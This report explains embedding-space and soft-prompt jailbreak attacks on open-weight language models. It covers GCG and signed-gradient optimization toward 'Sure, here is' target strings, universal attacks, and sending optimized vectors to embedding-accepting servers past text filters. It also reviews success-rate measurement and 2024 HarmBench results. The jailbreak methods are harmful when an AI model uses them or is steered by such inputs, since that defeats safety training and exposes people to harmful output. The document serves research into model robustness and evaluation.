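# Embedding-space and soft-prompt attacks on open-weight language models

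## How a language model reads text, and what holders of the weights can change

An embedding-space attack makes a language model do what its developer trained it not to do. The attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts a request before processing it further. The altered embeddings are a type of adversarial example, an input optimized to make a machine-learning system fail. The attack requires a copy of the model. Meta, Google, Alibaba and other developers publish *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Researchers use the attacks to find out what a person with bad intentions could get from such a model, and what a model still contains after training meant to suppress or delete it. Most of the published experiments used models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by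 2026 standards.

### From text to vectors and back

Before a language model processes a request such as "How do I pick a lock?", a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. This request probably becomes seven tokens, counting the question mark. English tokens mostly match words, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, so the model itself handles only numbers.

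The model holds a large table, the embedding matrix, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. A row is a vector, that is, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer of 2017), and it serves as the token's *embedding*. Training sets these numbers, and tokens with similar meanings end up with similar rows. Looking up a row is the same as a multiplication. Write the token as a vector t that has a 1 at the token's own place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else (a "one-hot" vector), multiply it by the embedding matrix E, and the token's row comes out:

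e = tE

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to distinguish text attacks from embedding-space attacks. A text attack can only change which entry of t is 1, so e is always a row of E. An embedding-space attack skips t and sets e directly to any values the attacker chooses.

Nothing later in the network checks that e is a row of the matrix. According to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, a model can process vectors that correspond to no token in its vocabulary. An attacker can therefore use inputs that no text would produce. There are a huge number of possible seven-token texts, but they are separate points, and no token lies one tenth of the way from "lock" to "door". An attacker can still use the vector at that position, or any other vector on or off the continuous path between the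 vectors for those two words.

The seven vectors, with information about their order added, pass through a stack of processing blocks. The stack usually has 12 to 96 blocks or more, according to an earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each token position has one vector of constant length, and every block computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. One part of the block, called attention, also brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "lock" comes to reflect that somebody is asking about picking the lock. The vectors at any layer after the input are the model's *activations*.

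After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by another matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model that receives "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again for the next one, so every new token depends on the reply so far as well as on the request.

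### What refusal training changes

A model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token in text from the web. It completes "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" more accurately if its weights encode the answer. It gains knowledge about locks, and about much more harmful subjects, in the same way.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and after that to prefer some replies to others. For the preference stage, they collect pairs of replies to the same request and mark one reply in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about how to embezzle money, where the chosen reply declines because embezzlement is a felony and the rejected reply starts to explain. Training makes replies like the chosen one more probable and replies like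 the rejected one less probable. This report calls all training of this sort *refusal training*, whatever the method.

For the lock request, refusal training shifts probability at the start of the reply from tokens that begin an answer to tokens that begin an apology. The training objective contains no term for removing what the model learned about locks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole approach as an after-the-fact "repair" of models that can already produce harmful text.

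The best evidence that knowledge stays in the model after refusal training is that successful attacks supply so little of it. The attacker typically optimizes for an opening of a few words, and the model writes the rest. Research on *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, provides indirect evidence. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that they could undo leading unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model within 16 steps of further training. Refusal training does not try to remove knowledge, so it presumably leaves at least as much behind as these methods do. This is an inference, however, and it does not show how accurate the remaining knowledge is.

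### The target string and the gradient

An optimization attack needs a number that measures how close it is to working. Zou and colleagues use the probability of a *target string*, the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is how to pick a lock". They report that once a model has produced such an opening, it tends to continue in the same vein. They do not use the probability of a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the model may be more likely to give a different one, and because a complete answer fits only one request. The target string repeats the request because, if it were only "Sure", the optimizer could make it likely by changing the subject, for instance with a suffix that asks for a joke.

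The quantity to minimize is the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target string y₁…y_H after the input x:

L = −log p(y₁…y_H | x) = −Σ log p(y_i | x, y₁…y_{i−1})

Suppose a target has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it. The whole string then has a probability of 0.004 and a loss of 5.5. The first token alone contributes 4.6 of this. The later tokens add little to the loss because they are natural continuations of the first.

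The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry for each input number, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Take an input vector with only two numbers, (0.4, −1.0), and a gradient of (2.0, −0.5). Raising the first number a little makes the loss go up, so the attacker should lower it. The second number should go up, and by less, since the loss is less sensitive to it. The standard rule subtracts a small multiple α of the gradient:

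e_new = e − α∇L

With α = 0.1 the vector becomes (0.2, −0.95). The loss falls by about 0.1 × (2.0² + 0.5²), or 0.43, and the probability of the target rises from 0.4 percent to about 0.6 percent. This estimate is accurate only for small steps, so the attacker computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats. Real attacks do this with thousands of numbers at once. Schwinn and colleagues use a variant that keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Software for training neural networks routinely computes gradients, but it needs the weights to do so because it works backward through every layer.

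The rule fails for real tokens because the new vector will almost never be a row of the embedding matrix. *Greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, instead uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try. The attacker appends a suffix of arbitrary tokens to the request. For every position in the suffix, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector t gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there. GCG keeps the most promising replacements at each position, draws a random batch of single-token swaps from them, runs the model on each resulting text to get the true loss, adopts the best swap, and repeats the process. It has to compute the true loss because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. This makes GCG slow, since it runs the model on a whole batch of texts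 to change one token, whereas one step of an embedding-space attack moves all the attacked vectors together. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, GCG got the model to produce 88 of 100 target strings exactly. AutoPrompt, a similar earlier method that considers only one position at a time, reached 25 percent, and two methods that used continuous approximations of the tokens produced no exact matches.

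An attacker can optimize for one request or for many. An *individual attack* looks for a perturbation that works for a single request. A *universal attack* looks for one perturbation u that lowers the average loss over N requests, each with its own target:

minimize over u: (1/N) Σ L(F(e_i ‖ u), y_i)

Here e_i denotes the embeddings of the i-th request, the double bar denotes concatenation, and F is the model. To test a universal attack, researchers check whether u also works on requests not used in the optimization. Che and colleagues used only universal attacks because of *answer forcing*, a problem for any claim about hidden knowledge. With enough freedom, an optimizer can find an input that makes a model emit almost any given text, whether or not the model had the information. But one perturbation that elicits correct answers to many unseen questions can hardly contain all those answers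 itself.

The vectors that such an attack adds form a *soft prompt*, a sequence of input vectors that need not match any tokens. The idea came from *prompt tuning*, an ordinary engineering method for adapting a model to a task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few trainable vectors before the input of a frozen model and optimized them on labeled examples of a task. An organization can then keep one large model and a small file of vectors for each task, instead of a retrained model for each. Prompt tuning and soft-prompt attacks work in nearly the same way, since both freeze the weights and optimize the vectors by gradient descent on a cross-entropy loss. Prompt tuning fits the vectors to many examples of correct output, while an attack fits them to make the model agree to a request that its developer trained it to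 refuse, sometimes using only a single request. Neither changes the weights. Jurafsky and Martin say the same of plain-text prompts, which change only the context and the activations.

### Four levels of access

How much of this a person can do depends on which part of the computation they can reach.

| What the person can change | Who has this access |
|---|---|
| Text only | Users of a chat site or an ordinary programming interface (API) |
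| Input vectors | Anyone running a copy of the model; clients of a server whose operator accepts vectors |
| Activations | Anyone running a copy of the model with their own code |
| Weights | Holders of a downloaded or leaked copy; to a limited extent, customers of a fine-tuning service |

Che and colleagues use the term *model tampering* for attacks that change weights or internal vectors, including attacks that perturb input embeddings. Someone who holds the weights has every kind of access in the table and can choose whichever takes the least effort, or combine them. Fine-tuning the weights is the obvious alternative to an embedding-space attack. A customer of a fine-tuning service can influence the weights by submitting training examples, but usually cannot see the weights or change the vectors.

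Developers have not always tested their models against attackers who hold the weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering attacks, although Meta was about to publish the weights of both.

People who don't run the model themselves can sometimes supply input vectors too. vLLM has a server option that accepts vectors in place of text. The operator has to switch it on, and the documentation advises doing so only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, the manual for a commercial product built on vLLM, recommends the feature for privacy, since a client can convert a confidential prompt into vectors and send those with the text field left empty. The client needs the model's embedding layer or a compatible one, which anybody can download for an open-weight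 model. In principle, an attacker could optimize a soft prompt on a private copy and send it to someone else's server running the same model. A filter that screens incoming text would miss the attack because the text field would be empty, and neither manual discusses this possibility.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the model's reply is judged harmful. In 2023 researchers often judged replies by checking them against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in treating an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about thirty strings, among them "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This rule can count gibberish as a successful attack, and it misses detailed instructions that mention that the act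 is illegal.

Most later work uses a *judge*, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply is harmful. Some judges are classifiers trained for this purpose, such as the one that comes with HarmBench, a common collection of harmful test requests. Schwinn and colleagues used this classifier to judge their attacks in 2024. Other judges are general chat models with grading instructions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared both kinds with the majority verdicts of human raters on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier had a recall of 0.974, meaning that it caught nearly all the harmful replies, and a precision of 0.835, meaning that about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three small chat models missed far more harmful replies. The best caught 65 percent of them and the worst 6 percent, with precision between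 0.81 and 0.94. This is a preprint by a single author who did not tune the grading instructions, and larger judges may well do better, but the results suggest that the same set of replies could give very different success rates depending on the judge.

Someone with a private copy of an open-weight model can attack it without any limit on the number of attempts. Schwinn and colleagues therefore report a *cumulative* ASR, the share of requests for which at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. They proposed it mainly for unlearning, arguing that a model should not reveal deleted information even to someone who keeps asking.

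Cumulative success rates are higher than single-attempt rates, often much higher. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

Real attempts seldom follow this pattern. Suppose that half the requests succeed 20 percent of the time and the other half never do. The single-attempt average is still 10 percent, but the cumulative rate over 20 attempts is about 49 percent, because more attempts don't help with the second half. The attempts in *Soft Prompt Threats* are also not independent, because the 20 replies come from evenly spaced points along one optimization run. A cumulative ASR from one paper is therefore not comparable with a single-attempt ASR from another, and no simple formula converts between them.

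Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, 20 independent replies per request will produce at least one false flag for 33 percent of requests (1 − 0.98²⁰), making the model look broken.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this in practice. They gathered 6,642 human ratings of four open-weight models' replies to plain requests and to several text attacks. In one comparison, an attack that samples a great many replies had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. The four judges were on average hardly better than guessing; the paper gives their mean accuracy as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another. Their accuracy on all replies would be higher, because the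 human raters saw only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge gets right.

A common correction, which both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use, is to multiply the reported ASR by the judge's precision, so a reported 90 percent with a precision of 0.835 becomes 75 percent. But precision falls when truly harmful replies are rare, so a value measured on one set of replies may not hold for another attack or another model. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored compliance, not accuracy, so they could mark instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not work. A high ASR by this standard shows that the model stopped refusing, but not that its answers were correct. The study covered only text attacks, so it does not show how often judges err on replies to embedding-space attacks, which can push a model into stranger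 output than any text would.

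## Noise on word vectors in text classifiers, 2016 to 2021

For years before anyone attacked chat models this way, researchers used gradient steps to change embeddings. They did it during training to make text classifiers more accurate. A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a movie review. The technique is a form of *adversarial training*, which came from image recognition. In that field, at each training step, the researcher computes a small change to the image that makes the current model do worse, then trains the model to label the changed image correctly.

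Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied adversarial training to text. One-hot word vectors don't allow small changes, so they perturbed the embeddings instead. Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and was standard before transformers. They trained it first to predict the next word and then to classify.

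### The perturbation formula and the normalized embeddings

Write s for the embeddings of all the words in a review, placed end to end, and y for the correct label. The perturbation is

r_adv = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

The gradient g points in the direction in which the log-probability of the correct label rises fastest. The minus sign reverses this direction, and dividing by the length of g makes the perturbation ε long. For an input of two numbers, with g = (0.6, −0.8) and ε = 0.5, the length of g is 1, so the perturbation is (−0.3, 0.4). To a first approximation, this lowers the log-probability of the correct label by 0.5, for example from a probability of 90 percent to about 55 percent. Training then minimizes the sum of two losses, one at s and one at s + r_adv, both with the correct label.

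This version needs labeled reviews, but Miyato and colleagues also used *virtual adversarial training*, which works without labels. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction and penalizes the change. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are the same. At the unperturbed input, both the divergence and its gradient are zero, so the method computes the gradient at a point a small random step away.

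Both versions had a loophole. Because the perturbation has a fixed length, training could make it harmless by making the embeddings longer. If every embedding became 100 times as long and the weights of the next layer shrank by the same factor, the classifier would give the same answers as before, but the perturbation would have only a hundredth of its effect. Miyato and colleagues closed this loophole by normalizing the embedding v_k of each word k:

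v̄_k = (v_k − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance of the embeddings over the vocabulary, computed separately for each position in the vector and weighted by how often each word occurs in the training data. The normalized embeddings keep the same scale even if the raw ones grow or shrink. Normalization alone did not improve accuracy. On movie reviews, the error rate was 7.33 percent without it and 7.39 percent with it.

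A fixed scale also lets us calculate how small the perturbations were. On the movie reviews, an ε of 5.0 worked well. The average review had 239 words, each embedded as 256 numbers, for a total of about 61,000 numbers. With a variance of 1 each, they form a vector with a length of about √61,000, or 247. The perturbation had a length of 5, about 2 percent of the input's length.

### Error rates on reviews

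The main test used IMDB, a collection of movie reviews with 25,000 labeled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabeled ones and 25,000 for testing. Miyato and colleagues also tested on Elec, a set of Amazon reviews of electronics, and on snippets from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that the classifier got wrong.

| Training method | IMDB | Elec | Rotten Tomatoes |
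|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39 | 6.24 | 17.9 |
| Random noise, labeled reviews | 7.20 | – | – |
| Random noise, labeled and unlabeled reviews | 6.78 | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21 | 5.61 | 16.8 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91 | 5.54 | 19.1 |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | 6.09 | 5.40 | 16.6 |

On IMDB, virtual adversarial training prevented about 370 mistakes in 25,000 reviews and roughly matched the best earlier error rate, 5.94 percent. It made the classifier worse on Rotten Tomatoes, which has fewer than 10,000 labeled snippets averaging 20 words. The unlabeled text came from a much larger pool of Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on unlabeled text outweighed the loss on labeled text, so training did more to make predictions stable than to make them correct.

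The rows for random noise show how much the gradient contributes. In 61,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/250 of its length along the gradient, so it hardly raises the loss. Every adversarial method did better on IMDB than either kind of noise. But noise on labeled and unlabeled reviews together achieved about 40 percent of the full improvement, so some of the benefit came simply from training for steady predictions on unlabeled text.

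Adversarial training also changed which words had similar embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", because next-word prediction gives similar embeddings to words that fit in the same places in a sentence. This is unhelpful for classifying reviews, since a small change to an embedding could turn praise into criticism. After adversarial training, "bad" was the 19th-nearest word to "good", and after virtual adversarial training it was the 21st.

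### FreeLB and SMART

In 2019 two groups applied the idea to pretrained transformers such as BERT, whose smaller version has 110 million parameters. They perturbed the embeddings while fine-tuning the model for a task.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, replaced the single gradient step with several. The goal is to find the weights θ that do best against the worst perturbation δ within a limit ε:

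min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here X is the embeddings of the text, f_θ the model and E the average over the training data. FreeLB starts from a random perturbation, takes a step that raises the loss, and shortens the result if it exceeds the limit. It repeats this two or three times before updating the weights. The usual multi-step method trains only on the final perturbation, while FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps for a single update. This takes almost no extra computation, because calculating the gradient for the perturbation also yields the gradient for the weights. In effect, the model trains on several differently perturbed copies of each text. Zhu and colleagues did not normalize the embeddings.

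FreeLB raised the smaller BERT model's score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, by 0.3 points.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added a smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss:

R = (1/n) Σ max over ‖x̃_i − x_i‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x̃_i), f(x_i))

SMART's penalty compares the model's output at the perturbed embeddings x̃ with its output at the original embeddings x, using ℓ, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. FreeLB compares the perturbed output with the correct label. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of only 30 percent, and the perturbation doesn't change its output. FreeLB's loss is high, but SMART's penalty is zero, and only the ordinary loss on the clean text corrects the mistake. Virtual adversarial training works on the same principle, and Jiang and colleagues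 acknowledge earlier uses of the penalty; they claim only to be the first to apply it to fine-tuning pretrained language models. Their experiments used one ascent step and let each number in the embeddings change by at most 0.00001.

SMART's most striking result was on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with only 2,500 training examples. The smaller BERT's accuracy rose from 63.5 to 71.2 percent. SMART combines the smoothness penalty with a second component that keeps the model's outputs from changing much between updates, and either one alone produced all or nearly all of this gain. Accuracy was 71.2 percent with only the penalty and 70.8 with only the second component. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, where SMART raised accuracy from 84.5 to 85.6 percent. There, accuracy was 85.4 percent with only the penalty and 84.8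 with only the second component.

A year later, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, questioned whether the gradient steps were necessary. They kept SMART's penalty but replaced the worst-case perturbation with random noise. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, their best run with RoBERTa-large scored 71.2, against 71.1 for FreeLB and 70.6 for SMART. By their count, their method needs about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, and FreeLB with three ascent steps needs four times. The extra computation still discourages people from using FreeLB. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a language-processing competition, reports that FreeLB and a KL penalty that needs less computation gave identical scores on a small model, and that the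 team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger one.

This result is hard to reconcile with the IMDB experiment, in which noise did clearly worse. Loss functions don't explain the difference, because the IMDB experiment also combined its noise on labeled and unlabeled reviews with a KL penalty. However, the models and tasks were very different, and Aghajanyan and colleagues took FreeLB's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the method. The worst-case direction may also matter less for a model with extensive pretraining. If random noise can improve accuracy as much as a gradient step, better accuracy is not evidence that a model resists an attacker who follows the gradient.

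### Why the authors saw no threat

Miyato and colleagues considered and dismissed the possibility of an attack. They note that adversarial training can serve either as a defense or as *regularization*, which covers techniques that keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They proposed their method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier" because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker "presumably does not have access to the word embedding layer". An attacker who could only type text could not enter the perturbed vector. Gradient attacks that search for real tokens were a separate problem.

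The perturbations also had to be small, because the method assumes that the correct label stays correct after the perturbation. If a perturbation moved "good" all the way to "bad", the training would teach the classifier to call a bad review positive. Zhu and colleagues limit the size for this reason, to preserve the meaning of the text. They also point out that changing embeddings is strictly more powerful than changing words. In 2019 this was an argument for a better training method, since a model that is robust to the stronger change should also be robust to the weaker one.

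Zhu and colleagues wanted accuracy on ordinary, unmodified text and explicitly set the security benefits aside. They nevertheless ran something close to an embedding-space attack, taking 2,000 ascent steps from each test example to find the largest possible rise in the loss nearby. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00014 after FreeLB. But they limited the size of the perturbations so that a reference model still classified every example correctly, so the test measured how smooth the model was close to real text and could not show how far an attacker would have to go to change the answer.

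By 2021 some researchers were evaluating the same training as a defense. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes. On IMDB, where they let it change at most 10 percent of the words, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.1 to 10.3 percent. With FreeLB it fell only to 29.4 percent. They then removed FreeLB's limit on perturbation size and took more ascent steps, calling this version FreeLB++. Accuracy under attack rose to 45.3 percent, with 93.2 percent on unmodified reviews. The number and size of the steps still limited the perturbations. Accuracy on clean text peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30. The small perturbations in the earlier papers therefore suited their goal but were too small for a good defense.

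On a set of news articles, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than plain FreeLB against BERT-Attack, another word-swapping program. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of training for sentiment classifiers. They concluded that changing the text protected better against attacks, while perturbing embeddings did more for accuracy on new data. They tested basic versions of embedding perturbation and expected improved variants to do better, which may explain part of the disagreement. The choice of settings remains a problem for such comparisons. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses FreeLB as a baseline defense with the perturbation limits of the original paper, which Zhu and colleagues had chosen for accuracy.

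### From classifiers to chat models

In 2019, before researchers began to attack chat models, anyone could download the weights of BERT and RoBERTa and perturb their embeddings, but an attacker had little to gain from it. Making a private copy of a classifier label a bad review as positive only produces a wrong label on the attacker's own computer. Attacking a private copy of a chat model is more useful because the model can generate text the attacker wants, without involving anyone else's system.

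The optimization goal also differs, because an attack on a two-label classifier only has to make the correct label less likely, while an attack on a chat model has to make a whole target string likely.

The size limit also loses its purpose in an attack. In classifier training, it preserves the meaning of the text so that the label stays correct. An attacker can leave the request's embeddings unchanged and append new vectors, which have no original meaning to preserve. Schwinn and colleagues, who cite SMART and FreeLB as forerunners, did not limit the size of their perturbations because they wanted to know the worst that a model could produce. The attacker's remaining concern is that vectors unlike any real token might make the reply incoherent.

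A model can therefore be very stable within the small distances that FreeLB and SMART used and still fail against an attacker who uses larger perturbations. Researchers who later trained chat models to withstand continuous perturbations also had to choose the size of the training perturbations.

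## The 2024 soft-prompt attack on safety-tuned chat models

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) tested an embedding-space attack on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The model produced the target string for every request in the test set, after an average of 8.8 gradient steps. The paper mainly addressed how researchers should evaluate defenses, and its success rate measured only whether the target string appeared, not what the rest of the reply contained. The same group presented a full study at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, in which they attacked several chat models and compared the results with those of the leading text attacks.

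### Signed gradient steps

The attacker keeps the request's embeddings as they are and appends a few extra vectors, which usually start as the embeddings of filler characters. Write e for the embeddings of the request, u_t for the appended vectors after t steps, and y for the target string. Each step computes

u_{t+1} = u_t − α · sign(∇L(F(e ‖ u_t), y))

As before, F is the model, L is the cross-entropy loss, α is the step size, and the double bar joins the two sequences. The gradient is with respect to u. The sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1 or −1, so every number in the appended vectors moves by α in the direction that lowers the loss.

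Suppose the attack appends a single vector of two numbers, (0.5, −0.2), the gradient is (0.8, −0.1) and the step size is 0.01. The gradient's signs are +1 and −1, so the signed step changes the vector to (0.49, −0.19). An ordinary gradient step of the same size setting would give (0.492, −0.199), which hardly moves the second number. To a first approximation, the signed step lowers the loss by 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.009, and the ordinary step lowers it by 0.01 × (0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.0065.

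The difference is much larger when the gradient is small. With a gradient of (0.008, −0.001), the ordinary step would be a hundred times shorter, while the signed step would stay the same. The sign function was originally used to make the attack independent of the gradient's size. In the 2023 experiments, the attack worked without it but needed about ten times as many steps.

For the 2024 study, Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, descent with the gradient rescaled by its length, and momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. They found signed steps the most stable. Rescaling also makes the step independent of the gradient's size, so signed steps must have some further advantage. One possibility is that they move the numbers with small gradient entries as far as those with large ones. (The formula in the 2023 paper has a plus sign where this one has a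 minus. That is probably a misprint, since it would raise the loss.)

The attack sets no limit on how far the vectors may move, since they have no original meaning to preserve. The step size α still limits them loosely, because no number in a vector can move by more than tα in t steps. In the toy example, this limit is 2 after 200 steps.

Attacks may need only small perturbations to succeed. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper about a defense, examined successful attacks that changed the request's own vectors without restriction. The attacked vectors still had almost the same length and direction as the originals, so a limit on perturbation size would have to be very tight to stop attacks like these.

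### Individual and universal attacks

Schwinn and colleagues used this rule for both individual and universal attacks. An individual attack minimizes L(F(e_i ‖ u_i), y_i) separately for each request i. A universal attack minimizes the average loss over many requests with one shared set of vectors u, which the attacker can append to new requests without further optimization.

In both cases the loss measures only the target string, so the optimizer can keep making the opening more probable after the model already produces it. This can damage the rest of the reply. The study's first preprint, from February 2024, shows several signs of such overfitting. Schwinn and colleagues found that universal attacks from the last step of a run were less successful than those from earlier steps. On Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2, the universal attack's success rate fell from 87.1 to 71.2 percent as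 they appended more vectors. Some universal attacks on Llama models did better on unseen requests when the researchers optimized on a quarter of the data instead of half, probably because this meant fewer steps.

Although using more vectors sometimes hurt results, it made individual attacks on Llama 2 more successful, at least when the researchers checked only the first reply that began with the target string.

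The attack appends vectors instead of changing the request's own embeddings, also to avoid overfitting. The preprint warns that changing those embeddings could make the reply worse. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) disputes this and changes the request's own embeddings on four models.

### Success rates on HarmBench

The main experiment used requests from *HarmBench* (2024), whose standard set covers requests for help with hacking, illegal drugs, weapons, disinformation, harassment and similar things. The individual attack ran for 200 steps on each request. After every tenth step, the model generated a reply of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, and HarmBench's judge assessed whether it was harmful. An attack counted as successful if the judge flagged at least one of the 20 replies.

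By this measure, the attack succeeded on every request for every model in the main comparison. Two of these models had a defense called circuit breaking, and the attack ran for 2,000 steps on them. The attack also succeeded on every request in a separate test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is about ten times as large as the other models.

Schwinn and colleagues compared the attack with four text attacks. GCG, developed by Zou and colleagues, swaps tokens. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The fourth, an adaptive attack, requires a person to design a template for each target model. The table gives the success rates in percent. The first row, for requests sent without any attack, comes from HarmBench.

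| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 65.5 | 61.0 | 7.5 |
| AutoDAN | 89.5 | 93.0 | 0.5 |
| GCG | 89.5 | 87.5 | 34.5 |
| Adaptive attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Embedding-space attack (cumulative) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The PAIR and GCG labels appear to be swapped in Schwinn and colleagues' chart. Its legend gives 7.5 percent for GCG and 34.5 percent for PAIR on Llama 2, while HarmBench reports the reverse. The scores for the other two models fit the same pattern, so the table here follows HarmBench.

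Llama 2 is the hardest test of the three. Meta trained it over several rounds of red-teaming, and it refused every request when no attack was used. HarmBench reports that Mistral's developers took no specific safety measures. That model complied with almost half the requests without any attack.

The embedding-space attack was also much faster. It took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds per request on average, while the text attacks took 213 to 2,216 seconds, depending on the attack and the model. The adaptive attack, the only text attack with an equal success rate, took more than half an hour per request, and someone first had to design its template.

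For the universal attack, Schwinn and colleagues optimized one set of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and tested it on the other half. On Llama 2, it succeeded for 91.6 percent of the unseen requests after 20 optimization steps. They report this figure as an attack success rate (ASR) but the individual attack's result as a cumulative ASR, so the universal figure may reflect only one reply per request.

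Answer forcing is less likely to explain this result than the 100 percent result, because the same vectors worked on many unseen requests. However, both halves of the requests came from the same collection, so the attack might do worse on other types of request.

### Problems with the comparison

The embedding-space attack had 20 chances to succeed on each request, while most of the attacks it was compared with probably had one. The scores for PAIR and AutoDAN are identical to HarmBench's results for these three models, and the GCG scores differ by at most half a point, so Schwinn and colleagues seem to have taken the scores from HarmBench or repeated its procedure very closely.

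The preprint shows how much the extra chances can matter. It used an older set of requests and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase. On Llama 2, the individual attack succeeded 68.5 percent of the time when the researchers checked only the first reply that began with the target string, and 100 percent of the time when they checked replies throughout the run. The preprint quotes a score of 56 percent for GCG on the same model, from the paper that introduced both GCG and this set of requests. With roughly one try each, the embedding-space attack was about 12 points ahead of GCG, versus 65 in the HarmBench comparison. These figures are only a rough guide because the two experiments used different requests and scoring, but they suggest that much of the lead in the table came from the retries.

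Someone with a private copy of a model can retry text attacks too, so a fair comparison would give every attack the same number of tries or the same computing time. A cumulative rate of 100 percent is also weak evidence of how much the gradient contributes, because random noise can reach that rate too. Dubey, Chatziafratis and Sirri (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, eventually got an unsafe reply to every request in their test set by adding random noise to the request's embeddings.

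False alarms by the judge may also have raised the score, since each request had 20 replies that it could wrongly flag. HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels on 93.2 percent of a validation set, but that set contained only replies to text attacks.

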